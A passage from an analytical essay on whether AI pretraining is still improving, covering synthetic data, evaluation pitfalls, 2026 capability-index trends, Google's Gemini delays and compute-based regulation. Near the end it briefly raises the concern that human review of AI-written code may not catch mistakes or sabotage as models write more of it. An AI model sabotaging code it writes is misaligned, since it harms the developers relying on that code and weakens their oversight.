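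A stronger teacher doesn't guarantee better data either. Kang and colleagues found that a model with 8 billion parameters produced better training text than one with 3 billion, but one with 70 billion was no better than the 8-billion model and sometimes worse. Results like this are a good reason to run ablations like Borgeaud's. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used much the same procedure, testing each recipe by training a model on 21 billion tokens before producing a dataset of 486 billion.

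Synthetic data that developers include unintentionally may be a harder problem. All the reassuring experiments depend on controlling the mixture, but a developer who collects text from the web can't always tell which pages a model wrote. According to gdymind's notes, Dean said that text from weaker models can hurt performance and that Google spends a lot of time on filtering. Watermarks help identify AI-generated text, but many models don't add them.

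### Knowing what works

Each of these methods needs testing, and Borgeaud regards evaluation as one of the main difficulties in pretraining. His team tries ideas on small models. An improvement found there must still help in a far larger model and after post-training, which can add the same ability anyway or hide the improvement's effect.

Limited data makes the first of these harder. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens and found that the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. A team that chose the number of epochs using the small model would badly overfit the large one. Similarly, a test that used each token only once would favour a mixture of experts, even if the final run repeated its data often enough to reverse the result.

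Loss is also a less reliable guide when the training data changes. Kang and colleagues traced some of their models' loss to words, including Danish and Turkish ones, that were common in the test text but rare in the training text. One dataset can therefore appear better than another because it happens to be more similar to the test text.

Models may learn from public benchmarks, a weakness that Dean mentioned. A developer can remove exact copies of the questions from the training data, as Chai and Xiong did with their test text, but this will miss paraphrases, which rewriting web pages produces in bulk. In their conversation, one of the Gemini co-leads called evaluation "incredibly hard" and underappreciated, and gave this kind of leakage as one reason.

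Google keeps some tests private. According to gdymind, Dean said the Gemini team revises its internal benchmarks with each iteration. The team is most comfortable working on abilities where the model scores between 5% and 30%, because a score near zero usually means progress will be difficult.

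## What did he expect of AI progress, and how have those expectations fared?

In the interview, Borgeaud saw no sign that progress would slow for at least another year. He thought AI would contribute to major scientific discoveries within a few years. He also expected agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) to speed up AI research, though people would still come up with most of the hypotheses. Continual learning, where a model keeps acquiring knowledge after its training ends, was a longer-term aim. Turck titled the episode's opening clip "We're ahead of schedule", and Borgeaud said progress had already exceeded what he expected when he began working on language models.

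### The pace of progress

The prediction about pace is the easiest to check, because Epoch AI tracks AI progress with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The index uses arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year.

A week before Turck published the interview, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro set a record of 155. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 raised the record to 174 on 9 November 2026. That 19-point rise took eleven months, while the previous 20-point rise, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5, took almost fourteen months.

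Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to record-setting models up to June 2026, gives 168 for mid-November, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 is at the very top of that range. Bogaart and colleagues warn that its score is "just one data point", and ending the comparison on a new record does make progress look faster. If we end it at the previous record, the 169 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached by late October, the pace is still at least 16 points a year.

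Progress was uneven, though. No model beat Claude Fable 5's June score of 162 before September, by which time the trend line had reached 165. Measured at the end of August, progress had slowed slightly, but Borgeaud's prediction was right over the whole year.

### Scientific discoveries

Borgeaud allowed a few years for major discoveries. In mathematics and theoretical physics they took less than one.

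OpenAI's AI produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the forces that hold atomic nuclei together. The written version runs to 1,147 pages, according to Linford's *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (2026). Physicists appointed by OpenAI have confirmed a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics before its release. The model also took 30 hours to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form, which was more labour than discovery because people had found the proof in the 1990s.

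All of these are theoretical results, which a model can produce without laboratory work. A new drug or material also needs experiments, which take time however good the hypothesis is, so Borgeaud's estimate of a few years may still be about right for those.

### Who does the research

Borgeaud was more specific about AI research. TeamDay quotes him as saying that much of his team's day-to-day work is "running experiments, babysitting experiments, analyzing data, collecting results". He expected agents to take over more of these tasks, especially in the following year. He said the interesting part is forming hypotheses and designing new experiments.

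Anthropic's figures from May 2026 fit this division of labour well. According to heeki's summary in *moving faster than policy*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, and engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Claude was still weaker at choosing which problems to work on, though the gap was narrowing. Eight times as much code needn't mean eight times as much research, because many experiments also need scarce chips. Web Directions' *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, a summary of a conversation with Logan Kilpatrick and Tulsee Doshi of Google, describes a similar arrangement there, in which Gemini already helps to develop Gemini while people set the strategy.

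Epoch AI tried to automate its own work, including planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In an earlier attempt by their colleague Anson Ho, AI had failed every task. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a repeat of the exercise in November with six models, including the two that then topped the ECI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. These results support Borgeaud's view that AI would speed researchers up before it replaced them. They also suggest that the ECI's rise overstates how much more useful models have become at ordinary work.

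The Yang–Mills proof fits less well, because an AI produced it, and a proof takes ideas as well as labour. But the Yang–Mills problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous list from 2000, so nobody had to work out that it was worth solving. A computer can also check a formal proof quickly and cheaply, whereas an idea about pretraining has to hold up in a series of training runs, the last of which may be very expensive. Models could therefore take over forming hypotheses in mathematics well before they do so in Borgeaud's field.

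### Continual learning

Turck's summary of the episode lists three possible routes to continual learning: tools, longer contexts and new ways of training. Dean regretted that Gemini 3 couldn't learn continually, according to gdymind's notes from NeurIPS. The Transcript Desk listed "self-learning" among the things that may come next in its account of a 2026 discussion between Gemini's co-leads.

Longer contexts have become less promising, at least for now. Kilpatrick and Doshi said that context windows had stopped growing, partly because longer ones cost too much, and that Google was focusing on using the available context better. Borgeaud gave no date for continual learning, so his expectation can't be checked against one.

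### Google's year

The field kept up its pace, but Google spent most of 2026 behind its rivals. The table compares the ECI score of Google's best model with the highest ECI score on four dates.

| Date | Highest score | Google's best score | Epoch AI's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | 153 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 153 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 154 |
| 19 February 2026 | 156 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 155 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 158 |
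| 13 August 2026 | 162 (Claude Fable 5) | 157 (Gemini 3.7 Flash) | 164 |
| 23 October 2026 | 169 (GPT-6 Astra) | 166 (Gemini 4 Argon) | 167 |

Gemini 3 Pro held the record for just over three weeks. In May, Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro, which was meant to compete with newer rivals, and promised to release it in June. In August, Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that the model had missed three release dates and was still in testing. Google had meanwhile released several of its smaller Flash models. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that the strongest of them ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories.

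Google also lost several people who had built Gemini. Noam Shazeer, one of its co-leads, left for OpenAI in June. On 5 August Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day and became its chair. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's technology chief, took over and became responsible for Gemini 4. Constantin reported that Gemini's two technical co-leads, Dean and Vinyals, left the same day to start Discovery Loop. Both had backed Borgeaud's account of Gemini 3 in late 2025.

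Three DeepMind engineers attributed the delay to Google's failure to make coding a priority, according to Nolan. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when the company was preoccupied with protecting its search business and competing with OpenAI on chat. Nolan's article does not mention pretraining. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says that Google delayed the model after internal tests showed it trailing rivals in areas such as coding.

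If anything, a weakness in coding suggests a problem with post-training, since reinforcement learning works well on code. This is only an inference, because Google could also have put too little code, or the wrong code, into its pretraining data. The departures are even weaker evidence about pretraining. The reasons employees gave Nolan included aggressive offers from rivals, frustration at being behind, and the chance to get rich by joining a company before it went public.

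Google recovered much of the lost ground in the autumn. In *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) gave Gemini 4 Argon a score of 166 and called this the closest Gemini had been to the frontier since February. In late November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested another version, Gemini 4 Neon, for *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, using a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance. They judged Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first.

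From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Argon, Google gained 13 points in about eleven months, almost exactly the field's long-run pace. It had gained only four of those points by mid-August. Google's bad year was therefore partly due to timing, though customers and employees waiting for a better model had good reason to care about the delay.

### How much of this was pretraining?

The ECI scores finished models, so it doesn't isolate pretraining. Epoch AI found that among models without reasoning training, the highest score rose by only 6 points a year. Pretraining may not account for all 6, since those models still get other kinds of post-training. It may also account for some of the other 8 points in the overall yearly rise, since the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues showed that better pretraining makes later reinforcement learning more productive.

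The comparison also stops too early to test Borgeaud's claim. The last model on Epoch AI's non-reasoning line is GPT-4.5, from February 2025. Epoch AI treats every later model as a reasoning model, so the line can't show whether progress from pretraining sped up, slowed down or held steady in 2026.

Although GPT-4.5 was seen as a disappointment, it scored 138, about two points above the trend for models of its kind. It suffered by comparison with the full version of o1, a reasoning model that had come out two months earlier and scored 143. So GPT-4.5 is poor evidence that pretraining had stopped working.

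Gemini 4 is the most relevant case because it came from the laboratory where Borgeaud helped lead pretraining. But a jump in the index is not enough to identify its cause, and neither is a missed deadline. The jump could be attributed to pretraining only if Google published the comparison that was missing for Gemini 3.

### What turns on the answer

Whether pretraining is still improving affects how long AI progress can continue at its current pace. If it has stopped improving, progress depends on post-training and on letting models think for longer, and should slow once developers have used up the easy gains from those methods. If it is still improving, post-training starts from a better model each time. Progress should also be broader, because pretraining teaches models facts and patterns in subjects where no program can check the answers.

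Better methods also make training compute a worse guide to what a model can do. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but scored 12 points higher, so ranking the two by compute would have put them in the wrong order. Much of that gap probably comes from reasoning, however, which makes it weak evidence about pretraining methods in particular. Size is no better a guide. In April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, scored 145, matching the record Gemini 2.5 Pro had set about a year earlier. But small models can learn from text that larger ones write, so a model like this may still depend on someone having first trained a larger, more expensive one.

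This matters for rules that use compute as a proxy for danger. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. If better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained with 1.25 × 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold, could do what once took 10²⁵. The threshold would still cover the most powerful models, since their developers usually spend the most compute. It would miss models that reach the same abilities later with less compute, and these will often come from more developers, some of whom publish the weights. Regulators who want to cover such models have to test what they can do.

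Compute is also a poor predictor of when abilities will appear. A developer can add them through post-training months after pretraining ends, so a safety test on an early version may be out of date by release.

AI's growing role in research makes forecasting even harder. Bogaart and colleagues note that AI could speed up progress by contributing to AI research. heeki reports that Anthropic outlined three futures, ranging from stalled progress to full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. heeki's more immediate concern is that human review of AI-written work is already becoming the bottleneck. A company whose models write most of its code may therefore struggle to check that code for mistakes or sabotage, even if the models never become able to run research themselves.

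Agents could greatly help a pretraining team that advances through hundreds of small, tested improvements, because they can run many small experiments at once, around the clock. But someone still has to pay for the chips, and if agents find promising ideas faster than the team can test them at full scale, the supply of chips will limit how fast the team progresses.
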